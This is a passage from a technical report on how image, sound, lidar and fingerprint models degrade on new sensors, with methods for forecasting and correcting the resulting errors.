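Lens led by more than 20 points on the original photographs but had no lead in any of the new set-ups. An unlucky choice of pictures can't explain this, because Lens also leads on the same 20 pictures in the original benchmark. But 20 pictures are far too few to conclude that automatic exposure is better, since its advantage was never more than 1.6 points and a single picture makes up 5% of the sample.

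Using the large print instead of the small one, with the same zoom, camera, lamp and settings, raised accuracy with automatic exposure by 32 points, more than Lens gained on either of the original benchmarks. In the first set-up, most of the pictures occupied only about 310 by 235 pixels of the photograph, fewer than in the digital file, so some detail was lost before any model received the image.

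The set-up also affected some models far more than others. With automatic exposure, OpenCLIP-b and DINOv2-b had almost equal accuracy on the original photographs, at 37.8% and 36.5%. On the small prints, OpenCLIP-b reached 59.7% and DINOv2-b 83.3%. On the large prints, they reached 100% and 95%. The effect of Lens also varied by model. On the small prints, it raised the accuracy of the plain ResNet-50 from 20% to 33% but lowered that of a version trained with AugMix and DeepAugment from 64.3% to 53.0%.

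Yuan and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the discrepancy: the quality of the prints and photographs, the part of the frame the camera used to measure light, the lamps, and the camera and lens. The photographs taken with automatic exposure in the original benchmark look dark and blurred. A camera that measures the whole frame, including a large white page, may well underexpose a small picture in the middle. However, automatic exposure did much better in the first rebuilt set-up, which also had a small picture on a white page. The two cameras may have measured the light differently, but nobody can check this without the uncropped originals.

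A pilot study with real objects was consistent with the results from the rebuilt set-ups. The team photographed scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog under three kinds of lighting. Automatic exposure averaged 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. Four objects provide little evidence of a general pattern, but the result rules out printing as the only reason Lens lost its advantage.

The results of a sensor-variation benchmark can evidently depend on how its pictures were captured. The published figures for ImageNet-ES-Diverse are correct for its photographs, but a developer can't assume that methods will rank the same with another print size or camera. The finding that exposure affects accuracy is more robust, because in every set-up the best manual setting for each photograph was at least eight points more accurate than automatic exposure. This gap exaggerates what a real controller could achieve, since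 a model with 27 attempts at a picture will sometimes be right by luck.

### Microphones left out of training

Microphones differ in which frequencies they strengthen or weaken, and phones and recorders differ in how they then process the signal. DCASE, an annual sound recognition challenge, has tested for years how well software handles these differences. In its acoustic scene task, a model must identify which of ten kinds of place, such as a park, an airport or a tram, a one-second recording comes from.

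*Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings made in parallel on four devices in several European cities. Device A is a high-quality recorder, and B, C and D are consumer devices. The organisers added ten simulated devices, S1 to S10, by applying impulse responses to recordings from A. An impulse response describes how a device reacts to a single sharp click, and software can use it to estimate how the device would change any other sound.

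Training data came from A, B, C and S1 to S3. The final test also included D and S7 to S10, which the organisers labelled only as unknown. These are some of the results published by DCASE, as accuracy in per cent:

| Entry | A | Average of known devices | D | S7 | S8 | S9 | S10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karasin (winner) | 70.6 | 64.1 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.1 |
| Luo (third) | 70.7 | 61.9 | 42.1 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
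| Ramezanee (seventh) | 65.6 | 59.8 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 56.1 | 55.3 |
| Zhou (eleventh) | 67.5 | 60.0 | 49.3 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 39.7 |
| Organisers' baseline | 64.8 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 45.3 | 51.7 |

The entries from Ramezanee and Zhou were practically equal on known devices, but Ramezanee's was almost 16 points better on S10 and eight points worse on D.

Progress was least visible on D, the only unknown device in this test that physically exists. The winner beat the baseline by nine points on both the known devices and the four simulated unknown ones, but had the same accuracy as the baseline on D. Of the 31 entries, 27 beat the baseline overall, but only 11 did so on D. The simulated recordings all came from device A's microphone, so they lack D's noise, distortion and processing. Digital edits to a photograph have the same weakness. However, one real device is too few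 to show that simulation is generally misleading.

Unfamiliar cities did little harm compared with unfamiliar devices. The test included two cities absent from the training data, and the winning system scored 62.1% in those and 61.4% in the cities that were in the training data. This makes it more likely that the devices themselves caused most of the loss on unknown devices.

The gap between known and unknown devices arose partly because the organisers identified the known devices in the test, and most teams tuned a separate model to each. Ramezanee's three entries had identical results on every unknown device but averaged 54.8%, 56.2% and 59.8% on the known ones, so the gap grew from less than one point to almost six solely through better results on known devices.

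Some devices are also harder than others. In the development test, before any tuning to individual devices, the baseline's accuracy was 48.1% on S4, which had supplied no training data, compared with 48.5% on S1 and 47.3% on S2, which had both supplied some.

The figures are low for such a long-running task because the 2025 models had to fit into 128 kilobytes and the organisers allowed only a quarter of the original training data. *Acoustic scene classification in DCASE 2020 Challenge* (Heittola, Mesaros and Virtanen, 2020) reports a best accuracy of 76.5% on an earlier task with several devices, against a baseline of 51.4%.

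### How a lidar's design and position change its data

A lidar sends laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives one point in space, and a detector has to find cars and people in the resulting cloud of points. Many vehicle lidars stack their beams vertically and sweep them in a circle.

The number of beams determines how finely the lidar samples an object. Suppose 64 beams are spread evenly over 30 degrees from top to bottom. Neighbouring beams are then 0.48 degrees apart, which is 42 cm at 50 metres, so about four beams hit a person 1.7 metres tall. With 32 beams, the gap doubles and only about two hit the person. A detector that learned to recognise people from four lines of points may not recognise them from two.

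A lidar's scan pattern determines where its points fall. A rotating lidar scans the same rings on every turn, while some other designs trace curves that shift over time and gradually fill the gaps. Two lidars that measure the same number of points per second can therefore produce quite different point clouds of the same street.

The same lidar records different data when it is mounted differently. A beam that points 10 degrees downwards meets level ground about 10 metres away from a car roof 1.8 metres high, but less than 3 metres away from a robot half a metre tall. The sensor's position also changes which objects hide others and where the vehicle blocks the view. Small errors in the sensor's recorded angle displace distant points more than near ones, and an error of one degree moves a point 50 metres away by almost 90 cm.

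As with the fingerprint readers, the data sheet reveals such differences in advance, but not how many more errors they will cause.

### Lidar in new positions

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which one track tested lidar detectors on sensor placements absent from the training data. Entrants were not supposed to retrain for each placement. The main score was mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections; a perfect score is 1.

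The organisers' baseline reached an mAP of 0.605 and the winner 0.784. The difference is 18 percentage points, or about 30% in relative terms, though the report calls it an 18% relative improvement. Better training can evidently make a detector much more accurate on new placements. The results table has no scores for familiar placements, so we don't know how much accuracy either detector lost when the placement changed. The table also gives only one mAP per team, which could hide a placement where the detector does badly.

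The ranking also depended on the measure. The winning detector misjudged the speed of objects by 2.57 metres per second on average, compared with 0.58 for the runner-up. On a combined score that includes such errors, the runner-up did better, with 0.688 to the winner's 0.657.

Another track moved the lidar from cars to drones and four-legged robots. Entrants had labelled data from cars and unlabelled data from the new platforms, so the new sensors were not entirely unseen. In the final ranking, the winner's mAP was 58.5%. Its average precision for cars was 64.2% when a detection had to overlap the car's true position by at least 50%, but 25.4% when the required overlap was 70%. The runner-up scored lower by the looser standard (56.3%) and higher by the stricter one (29.3%). The looser standard might be enough for a robot that only has to avoid cars, but not for one that has to pass close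 to them.

The baseline is little help in judging these results because Kong and colleagues give two conflicting figures, 28.5% and 52.7%, for its precision on cars seen from the four-legged robot. The platforms also differ in how they move and where they operate, so this track does not isolate the effect of the lidar.

Many studies of 3D detection change even more at once by training on one public dataset and testing on another. *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with three camera-radar detectors and two datasets, View-of-Delft and TJ4DRadSet. Its method alters the camera images in software during training and teaches the detector to give stable results despite the changes. Trained and tested on View-of-Delft, the three detectors reached an mAP of 50.3%, 55.5% and 50.6%. The paper reports that the method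 also improved all three on the dataset left out of training.

The streets, traffic and sensors all differ between the two datasets, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement relates to the sensors. The method alters only the camera images, so it may help less than the paper's title suggests if the radar changes.

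## Attempts to forecast the error on a new sensor

Whether an error is predictable depends on what the forecaster knows. A company may have only results from other readers before it relies on reader B. With more effort, it can obtain unlabelled images from B, quality scores for those images, or results from a small trial with people it knows.

### Accuracy on a line

In many experiments, a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on new data surprisingly well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models. They tested each one on held-out data from the source of its training data (A) and on data from another source (B), then plotted the two accuracies against each other. They stretched both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. For many pairs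 of sources, the points then lay almost on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on B) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on A) + *b*

One of these tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and a second test set that other researchers had assembled in nearly the same way. The line explained 99.7% of the variation between 1,060 models. It fit less closely for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras that had supplied no training data and differed in angle, lighting and background. For those photographs, it explained 88% of the variation between networks already trained on everyday photographs, and 54% between networks trained from scratch.

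Where the line holds, a developer can choose the model with the best results on A and expect it to do best on B. To forecast the error itself, the developer also needs *a* and *b*, which differ from one change to the next. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the one behind ImageNet-ES) reports values for such lines. With those values, a model that is right 95% of the time on the original CIFAR-10 test would be right about 87% of the time on pictures with artificial fog and about 84% on the second test set. Finding the line in this way requires labelled data from B, which a company that has never used B does not have.

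Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines occur. Two classes are normally distributed around opposite means, and a linear classifier separates them. The new source multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ, and shifts the means in a random direction. Φ⁻¹(accuracy) is the distance from a class mean to the boundary divided by the noise, so it changes by the same factor, α/γ, for every classifier. The random shift hardly matters if there are many features, because its direction is then almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary.

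Some sensor changes do not fit this model. In the model, the two means stay opposite each other, but the hypothetical reader B lowered the contrast of both live and fake fingers. The pattern of the noise also matters. The line explained 93% of the variation when Miller and colleagues added noise with the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, but 44% when the noise was independent in every pixel. The raw noise of a camera chip is often closer to independent noise.

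The linear trend did not hold on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, where both staining and imaging differed. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong artificial changes to the training images reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it.

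Models that do better on familiar data can do worse on unfamiliar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in several real datasets. They warn that, in such cases, choosing models by their results on familiar data will miss those that do best on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the answer can be enough to reverse the relationship.

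The three spoof detectors that Rai and colleagues compared on the LivDet 2017 readers are a small example of both patterns. On average, their order was the same on new readers, where they were 67.6%, 65.1% and 64.6% accurate, as on the readers used for training. But when the Orcanthus supplied the training data, the order reversed on the Digital Persona:

| Detector | Accuracy on Orcanthus | Accuracy on Digital Persona |
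|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| Earlier detector 1 | 94.5% | 58.0% |
| Earlier detector 2 | 93.9% | 62.3% |

Three detectors are too few to establish or refute a linear relationship, but they do show that a ranking can hold on average and still mislead someone buying a particular reader.

### Other sensors as a forecast

A developer can also test a detector on several sensors left out of training and expect a similar result on the next one. The LivDet 2015 results can be used to check this method, with a detector's average accuracy on two readers it was not trained on serving as the forecast for the remaining reader. The table gives the largest forecast error for each training reader.

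| Training reader | New reader | Forecast | Actual accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossMatch | Digital Persona | 58.6% | 52.4% | −6.2 |
| GreenBit | Digital Persona | 70.8% | 87.5% | +16.6 |
| HiScan | CrossMatch | 83.5% | 63.4% | −20.1 |
| Digital Persona | HiScan | 72.5% | 60.1% | −12.4 |

Over all twelve combinations, the forecast missed by 9.2 percentage points on average. Accuracy on the training reader was a much worse guide, since it was always too optimistic, by 26.7 points on average. But a forecast of 83.5% when the actual accuracy was 63.4% would not have been very useful to a buyer.

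The three differences for any one training reader always add up to zero, so some misses in each direction were inevitable. But the Digital Persona was easier than forecast for the GreenBit detector and harder than forecast for the CrossMatch detector, which did not follow from that constraint. No single correction for the Digital Persona would have fixed both forecasts.

More images would hardly have helped. Each accuracy comes from roughly 2,500 test images, so chance in the choice of images accounts for about two points. The sample that matters for a forecast is the sample of sensors, and it contains two. Even all three results for the GreenBit detector, 71.2%, 87.5% and 70.4%, say little about a fifth reader. Under the usual assumptions of random sampling and a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next result is

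mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of sensors tested, *s* the standard deviation of their results and *t* a factor that is large for small samples. Here the interval is 76 ± 48, which runs from 28% to beyond 100%. If ten readers had shown the same average and spread, it would be ± 23 points. An unlimited number would still leave ± 19, because testing more readers measures the differences between them but does not make them smaller.

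A buyer may only want to know whether a sensor is acceptable, for example whether its false non-match rate (FNMR) stays below 5%. Suppose that a share *p* of all sensors would fail this requirement. The probability that none of *n* randomly chosen sensors fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Sensors tested, none of which failed | Upper limit on the share that would fail |
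|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three successes could therefore occur even if most sensors on the market would fail. Hardly any of the experiments on fingerprint readers, cameras or scanners included ten or more devices.

Tested sensors are not a random sample either. Researchers test devices that they own or can afford, and several of these may contain the same chip or come from the same manufacturer, so ten products can amount to fewer than ten independent tests. Manufacturers also release new designs after the test, and results from fifty-nine optical readers would be little help in predicting the error on a thermal one. But the limit may be too pessimistic for a buyer whose new reader closely resembles those already tested.

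### Estimates from unlabelled images

Once a new sensor is in place, images are cheap and labels are expensive. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate the error from the model's own confidence:

1. Run the model on labelled images from A that it has not seen. Suppose it gets 50 out of 1,000 wrong.
2. Sort the images by confidence and set a cut-off so that 50 of them lie below it. These need not be the 50 that the model got wrong.
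3. Run the model on unlabelled images from B and count how many lie below the same cut-off. If 180 out of 1,000 do, the estimated error is 18%.

The cut-off method's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on a newly collected version of ImageNet. Averaging the model's confidence, after a standard correction for overconfidence, gave estimates that were off by 6.0 points. But the cut-off method's error reached 18 points in one test where familiar categories contained new kinds of object.

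Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of change. Without further assumptions, labelled data from A and unlabelled data from B determine the accuracy on B only if they also determine how likely each answer is to be correct for every image from B.

A hypothetical spoof detector shows why. It accepts a finger as live if the print looks rough. On reader A, half the fingers are live, and 90% of live fingers and 30% of fakes look rough, so the detector is wrong 20% of the time. On reader B, 80% of the images look rough. There are at least three possible explanations:

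- More of the fingers are live than before, but live and fake fingers look the same as on A. The error is then 13%.
- There are more rough images, but a rough image is as likely to show a live finger as before. The error is then 23%.
- Half the fingers are still live, but reader B makes 70% of fakes look rough. The error is then 40%.

The unlabelled images are identical in all three cases, so any method must give the same estimate for each, and that estimate can be right in at most one. The detector's confidence does not help, because it is the same for every rough image. Choosing the right estimate requires knowing what kind of change took place. Ben-David's bound cannot be computed from unlabelled images alone either, because one of its terms requires labels from B.

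The cut-off method also makes an assumption about how the data change. Garg and colleagues prove that it works in a simple model where only the strength of a misleading clue changes. If the reliable clue also takes a narrower range of values on the new data, the method overestimates accuracy. A sensor with less contrast could well have this effect.

### Agreement between models

Baek and colleagues use several networks instead of one. They found that when accuracies on A and B lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie on a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate each network's accuracy on B from its accuracy on A. For a network that is 95% accurate on the original pictures, this method estimates 88% accuracy on the artificial fog, while the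 line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87%. The networks can be snapshots from a single training run, though the estimates are then slightly worse. A refined version also uses each pair's agreement on B and needs at least three networks.

A developer can check the estimate by seeing whether the agreement rates lie on a line, and has reason to distrust it if they do not. In most of the tests where they did, the refined version of the method was off by about two points or less. It did worst on the two collections closest to a change of sensor, with average errors of 5.5 points on the slides from a new hospital and 5.0 on the photographs from new wildlife cameras. A developer using the check would have had warning in both cases, because the line explained only 23% and 42% of the variation in agreement. The refined version was still more accurate than the cut-off method, which was off by about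 12 points on each collection.

The hypothetical contrast and texture rules disagree on 42% of reader B's images, which would have been a clear warning. But the disagreement would not show which rule had failed. If all the networks had learned to rely on contrast, they would have still agreed while making the same mistakes.

### Recent tests, including new scanners

Newer studies show progress but no general solution. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict performance on new data, and reports that they fail when the data contain a strong but misleading link between an object's class and some other attribute. The sensor can easily be that attribute, as it was for the hypothetical detector that learned to recognise the reader. Without such a link, the methods ranked results roughly correctly, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

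Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) included real changes of scanner in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They used 88 brain scans from one scanner to develop a network that outlines stroke damage, then applied it to 565 scans from 12 other scanners. Networks tend to be too confident about common classes, such as healthy tissue, and not confident enough about rare ones, so the team corrected the network's confidence separately for each class.

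For brain and prostate scans, the separate corrections reduced the average error in the estimated overlap with the true outline from 15.4 to 4.7 percentage points. These averages combine real scanner changes with artificial distortions, so the error for a new scanner alone could be larger or smaller.

Overall accuracy is also easier to estimate than sensitivity, the share of cases of each class that a model finds. Li and colleagues tested their method on two collections of everyday pictures and on photographs of skin lesions from seven other institutions. A combination of several estimates was off by 3.1 points on average for accuracy, but by 15.8 points for sensitivity. A clinic could therefore have a good estimate of accuracy but not of how many melanomas the model misses, which it needs to know.

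Choosing between models requires less information than estimating their errors. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a way to rank six chest X-ray models at a new hospital without labels. The rank correlation with their true order was as high as 0.943, which for six models with no ties means that only two neighbours in the ranking were swapped. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model was good enough to use.

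### Image quality scores

Fingerprint systems often check image quality before using a print. NFIQ 2, free software from NIST, scores a print's quality from 0 to 100. For prints pressed onto a contact reader, a higher quality score is meant to predict a higher comparison score with another print of the same finger, and so a lower risk of a false non-match. If this also held for new devices, a buyer could collect a few prints and forecast the error without comparing any of them.

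In *NFIQ2 on Contactless Fingerprints*, Libert (2021) applied NFIQ2 to prints that NIST employees had given on contact and contactless devices. The quality scores from version 2.1 correlated poorly with two matchers' comparison scores. The presentation gives no correlation coefficients, so it does not show how much predictive value the quality scores lost.

The number of ridge points that NFIQ 2 detected in the contactless images suggests that many were false. Some of its measures also seem to depend heavily on contrast, and a photograph can contain sharp, high-contrast detail that is useless for matching. Libert suggests, among other changes, retraining the software on contactless images. NFIQ 2 is itself a model trained on images from certain kinds of sensor, so it is also prone to the errors from a change of sensor that a buyer would want it to forecast.

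Even after retraining, a quality score would describe only one image, whereas a match depends on two. With VeriFinger, prints from the URU4000B matched each other almost perfectly but often failed to match prints from other sensors. A score that correctly rated the URU4000B's images as excellent would not have predicted these failures.

### A small trial on the new sensor

A trial with known people measures the error directly, and the trial can be very small if the failure is severe. The hypothetical reader C raised the FNMR from 0.18% to 34% at the old threshold. If 20 enrolled employees each tried it once, the probability of at least two false rejections would be 99.7%, compared with less than 0.1% on the old reader.

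Smaller changes take far more people. Suppose that the FNMR on the old reader is known to be 1% and the company wants to notice if it doubles. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (95% confidence, one-sided) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power). The normal approximation gives the number of independent comparisons:

*n* = [1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 793

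Because errors come in whole numbers, the exact requirement is slightly higher, about 850. The company would raise the alarm if it counted 14 or more false non-matches, which would happen about 5% of the time if the rate were still 1% and about 80% of the time if it had risen to 2%.

The comparisons have to come from different people, because repeated attempts by one person with dry fingers are not independent tests. With 494 people, as in the study of four optical readers, the company would have only a slightly better than even chance of noticing the doubling. If the company does not know the old rate and has to measure it with a separate group, it needs about 1,830 people for each reader. Having the same people use both readers would usually reduce that number.

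By the same formula, detecting a doubling of the false match rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 8,000 comparisons between different people. These are much easier to obtain, because 130 people form 8,385 pairs. But each person appears in 129 of those pairs, so one unusual finger can affect many comparisons, and the trial provides less evidence than 8,385 independent comparisons would.

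## Measures against sensor errors and how well they work

If a trial shows that a new reader causes too many errors, its owner can correct the images, correct the comparison scores or change the model. A buyer can also restrict the choice of sensors in advance or test again after every change.

Researchers usually test a correction on the same sensors whose data they used to fit it. That is enough for an organisation that will keep those sensors, but not for one that expects to buy others. For example, Grosz and colleagues trained spoof detectors to ignore the differences between three readers, but this hardly changed the average detection rate on a fourth reader.

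### Correcting the images

Ross and Jain's case study found an equal error rate (EER) of about 23% when matching fingerprint images from an optical Digital Biometrics reader against images from a capacitive Veridicom reader. Ross and Nadgir (2006), in *A Calibration Model For Fingerprint Sensor Interoperability*, later tried to reduce the errors between readers of these two makes by correcting the geometry of the images.

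One way to do this is to model how each reader distorts a finger and then recover the undistorted print, which requires detailed knowledge of the device. Ross and Nadgir instead estimated how the images from one reader are distorted relative to those from the other, much as engineers align two cameras by photographing the same chessboard:

1. They took eight pairs of images, each showing the same finger on both readers, and marked the matching minutiae by hand.
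2. They shifted and rotated the marked points to remove differences in how people had placed their fingers.
3. For each pair, they fitted a thin plate spline, a smooth function that moves every marked point in one image to its counterpart in the other.
4. They averaged the eight splines and used the result to move the minutiae of the Veridicom prints before matching.

The spline behaves like a thin metal sheet that somebody has pinned down at certain points and that bends as little as the pins allow. A point (*u*, *v*) in the first image gets the new horizontal position

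*u*′ = *h*₁ + *h*₂*u* + *h*₃*v* + Σ *w*ᵢ *U*(*r*ᵢ), with *U*(*r*) = *r*² log *r*²

where *r*ᵢ is its distance from the *i*-th marked point. A second equation of the same form gives the vertical position. The first three terms shift, stretch and slant the whole image, and the sum bends it locally.

Skin stretches differently at every touch, so the difference between a single pair of images reflects both the lasting difference between the readers and the random variation between the two touches. If this variation is independent across pairs, averaging eight pairs reduces its effect to about 35% (1/√8) of its original size.

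The test data came from 128 people, who each gave four prints of four fingers on both readers. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, the correction raised the share of genuine comparisons accepted from about 30% to about 70% with the VeriFinger matcher, and from about 35% to about 65% with Bozorth3. Despite this large gain, rejecting 30% of genuine attempts would still make the system useless for controlling staff access to a building. The correction moved the minutiae without adjusting their directions, so a version that also adjusted directions might do better.

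Ross and Nadgir also tried stretching the Veridicom images along their two axes, which gave a similar improvement. Much of the benefit probably came from correcting the scale, even though both readers nominally had the same resolution, 500 pixels per inch. Neither correction can recover parts of the finger that a reader did not record, and the Veridicom's window was 0.6 inches wide, compared with one inch on the other reader.

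The spline describes the difference between two particular readers, so adding a third means collecting new pairs of images and marking points on them. Nine readers form 36 pairs, each of which needs its own model. Converting all prints to the geometry of one reference reader would take only eight models, but a comparison between two of the other readers would contain the errors of two corrections. Ross and Nadgir wanted to develop a general model that selects the points automatically, and to calibrate readers with a rigid artificial finger. They tested the spline on only one pair of readers, so their results do not show how well it would work on an unseen pair.

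AlShehri and colleagues resized fingerprint images using the measured distance between ridges. This method requires no model of the fingerprint reader, so it can work with an unfamiliar device, but the equal error rate was still as high as 23% on the difficult pairs of sensors they tried.

### Correcting the scores

A correction to the comparison score leaves the image and the matcher alone, so it also works with commercial matchers whose manufacturers keep the details secret. The usual method converts each score *s* to a log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

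LLR(*s*) = log [*p*(*s* | same person) / *p*(*s* | different people)]

A positive value is evidence for the same person, a negative value is evidence for different people, and zero supports neither. Because the value means the same on every device, all devices can use the same threshold.

For the three hypothetical readers whose scores shifted, the formulas are 6(*s* − 3) on A, 4(*s* − 2.5) on B and 4(*s* − 1.5) on C. Suppose one attempt in 100 comes from an impostor and a false match costs 1,000 times as much as a false non-match. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then log(0.01 × 1,000 / 0.99), or about 2.3, on every reader.

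| Reader | FMR | FNMR | FNMR at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| B | 0.50% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| C | 0.50% | 7.8% | 34% |

The conversion greatly reduces the false non-match rate (FNMR) on C but increases false matches. It hardly changes the results on B, where the old threshold was already about right. B and C still perform much worse than A because the conversion can't separate overlapping scores. Finding the formulas also requires comparing samples from known people on every reader.

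### Two phones and the area around the eye

Alonso-Fernandez, Raja and colleagues (2017), in *Log-Likelihood Score Level Fusion for Improved Cross-Sensor Smartphone Periocular Recognition*, applied this method to photographs of the area around the eye. The pictures show both eyes of 28 people, with five pictures per eye from an iPhone 5S and five from a Nokia Lumia 1020. The team used five matching methods and combined their scores:

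fused score = *a*₀ + *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + …

Logistic regression sets the weights so that the fused score approximates the log-likelihood ratio. Less reliable methods receive less weight than they would in a simple average.

The best single method, which compares distinctive points in the pictures, had an equal error rate (EER) of at most 0.1% when both pictures came from the same phone, and 1.6% across the two phones. Adding a second method reduced the cross-phone EER to 0.9%, even though that method alone had an EER of 10.2%.

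The team also compared a single set of weights with separate sets for iPhone pairs, Nokia pairs and mixed pairs. In one experiment, they limited the best method to 200 points per picture and combined it with one other method. The EER for mixed pairs was 3.1% either way. But when they pooled all comparisons under one threshold, the EER was 2.7% with common weights and 1.4% with separate ones. Knowing which phones took the pictures thus helped put the scores on one scale, but it did not make pictures from different phones easier to match.

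The study covers only two phones and does not test the weights on a third. The paper also doesn't mention a separate group of people for fitting the weights, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated. The best combination was also slow. On a laptop, one of its two methods took almost 12 seconds to process a picture and the other about a second per comparison, although faster code might help.

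### When the system has to guess the device

Device-specific weights are useful only if the device that took the sample is known. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and colleagues, 2010) describes an entry to a 2007 evaluation in which the software had to identify the device automatically. Each attempt consisted of a face image and three fingerprints. The references came from a digital camera and an optical fingerprint reader, but the new samples could also come from a webcam or a thermal reader.

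The team tried to infer the device from quality measurements, such as the brightness and focus of a face image. This misidentified the webcam in 0.4% of cases for the 51 people in the training data, but in about 18% of cases for 156 new people. Both cameras had supplied training data, so new people and recordings alone were enough to raise the error rate. A third camera would always have been misidentified, because the software could only assign it to one of the two cameras in its training data.

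Inferring which sensor had been used was so unreliable for fingerprints that the team used one formula for both fingerprint readers unless they knew which one had taken the prints. The table gives the EER in per cent.

| Source of the new samples | Device known | Device not known |
|---|---|---|
| Digital camera and optical reader | 1.55 | 2.88 |
| Webcam and optical reader | 1.91 | 2.55 |
| Digital camera and thermal reader | 6.97 | 6.69 |
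| Webcam and thermal reader | 9.26 | 9.24 |
| All together | 5.49 | 7.02 |

The thermal reader did far more harm than the webcam, even when the software had information about which device was in use. Lack of this information mainly disadvantaged people who used the better fingerprint reader.

Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues then discarded scores from poor-quality samples. When the device was known, this lowered the overall EER from 5.49% to 4.45%, or to 4.17% if attempts with no adequate sample were excluded. However, the quality limit for fingerprints from the thermal sensor, which they had chosen on the training data, raised the EER from 9.26% to 11.15% when the webcam was also in use. They dropped this limit after seeing the results on the evaluation data, so the overall gain is probably slightly overstated.

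Poh, Bourlai and colleagues (2009) report on the whole evaluation, which covered 22 systems from seven teams, in *Benchmarking Quality-Dependent and Cost-Sensitive Score-Level Multimodal Biometric Fusion Algorithms*. They conclude that the systems that performed best under a change of device used quality measurements. But according to Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues, one system without them came third when the organisers ranked entries by their errors at a threshold fixed in advance. Quality measurements can evidently help, but a good method without them can beat many that use them.

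### A score correction tested on new readers

In *Interoperability of Fingerprint Sensors and Matching Algorithms*, Lugini (2014) tested a score correction on fingerprint readers left out of its training. The data came from the four optical readers of the West Virginia study and from inked cards. A random forest classified each pair of prints as coming from the same finger or from different fingers, using the matcher's score and measurements of the two images, such as their quality, their texture and the rotation needed to align them.

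When all the readers supplied training data, a preliminary version by Marasco and colleagues had reduced the FNMR from 6.7% to 3.7% at an FMR of 0.005%. The benefit depended heavily on the matcher. With a single decision tree instead of a forest, Lugini reduced the FNMR of the Identix matcher from 6.3% to 3.0%, but that of Bozorth3 only from 10.5% to 10.3% and that of BIO-key from 1.95% to 1.92%. Some of the other learning methods increased the errors of the last two matchers.

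To test the correction on new readers, Lugini trained the forest on four of the five sources and used the fifth for the new print, leaving out each source in turn. The correction lowered the error rates in all five cases. The corrected rates were close to those of a forest trained on all five sources for the Guardian, the TouchPrint and the Seek, but clearly higher for the digID and the inked cards.

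Lugini concludes that an organisation can keep the existing correction for a while if the new reader is at least as good as its old ones. This fits the results, since the digID had the highest same-reader EER of the four with all three matchers. But the Guardian and the Seek come from the same manufacturer and use the same silicone membrane, so when one was left out, the training data still included a similar reader. Only the TouchPrint result shows that the correction can work well on a reader when the training data includes no similar one. The training and test prints also apparently came from the same people, which would not be the case in a real installation.

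Lugini also examined a simpler measure, the quality check at capture. NIST had recommended retaking prints in the two worst of five quality grades. When both prints came from the same reader, genuine pairs rarely had low scores as long as one print was in the best three grades. Low scores were much more common when the prints came from different readers, and Lugini concludes that both prints should be in the best two grades. This rule would reject more prints at capture, so some false non-matches would become failures to acquire.

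### Changing the model

A developer who trains a model on several sensors normally minimises the average error across them, which can favour a model that performs poorly on one sensor. For example, a model with error rates of 1%, 1% and 10% on three door readers has a lower average (4%) than a model with 5% on each. However, an attacker who can choose the door could target the reader with the 10% error rate. Minimising the largest of the three error rates would select the second model, but this only limits errors on sensors in the training set.

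In pathology, Carloni and colleagues (2025) reduced the variation between six scanners by 27% with extra training on only three kinds of scanner. This helped on unfamiliar devices, but most of the variation remained. Similar training in other experiments made some predictions less accurate, so developers also have to retest performance on the original task.

Developers can also simulate other sensors by changing the brightness, blur or noise of their training data. Like training on several real sensors, this protects only against the kinds of change in the training data. In the 2025 DCASE sound recognition challenge, the winning entry beat the organisers' baseline by nine points on unfamiliar simulated devices but did not beat it on the unfamiliar real device.

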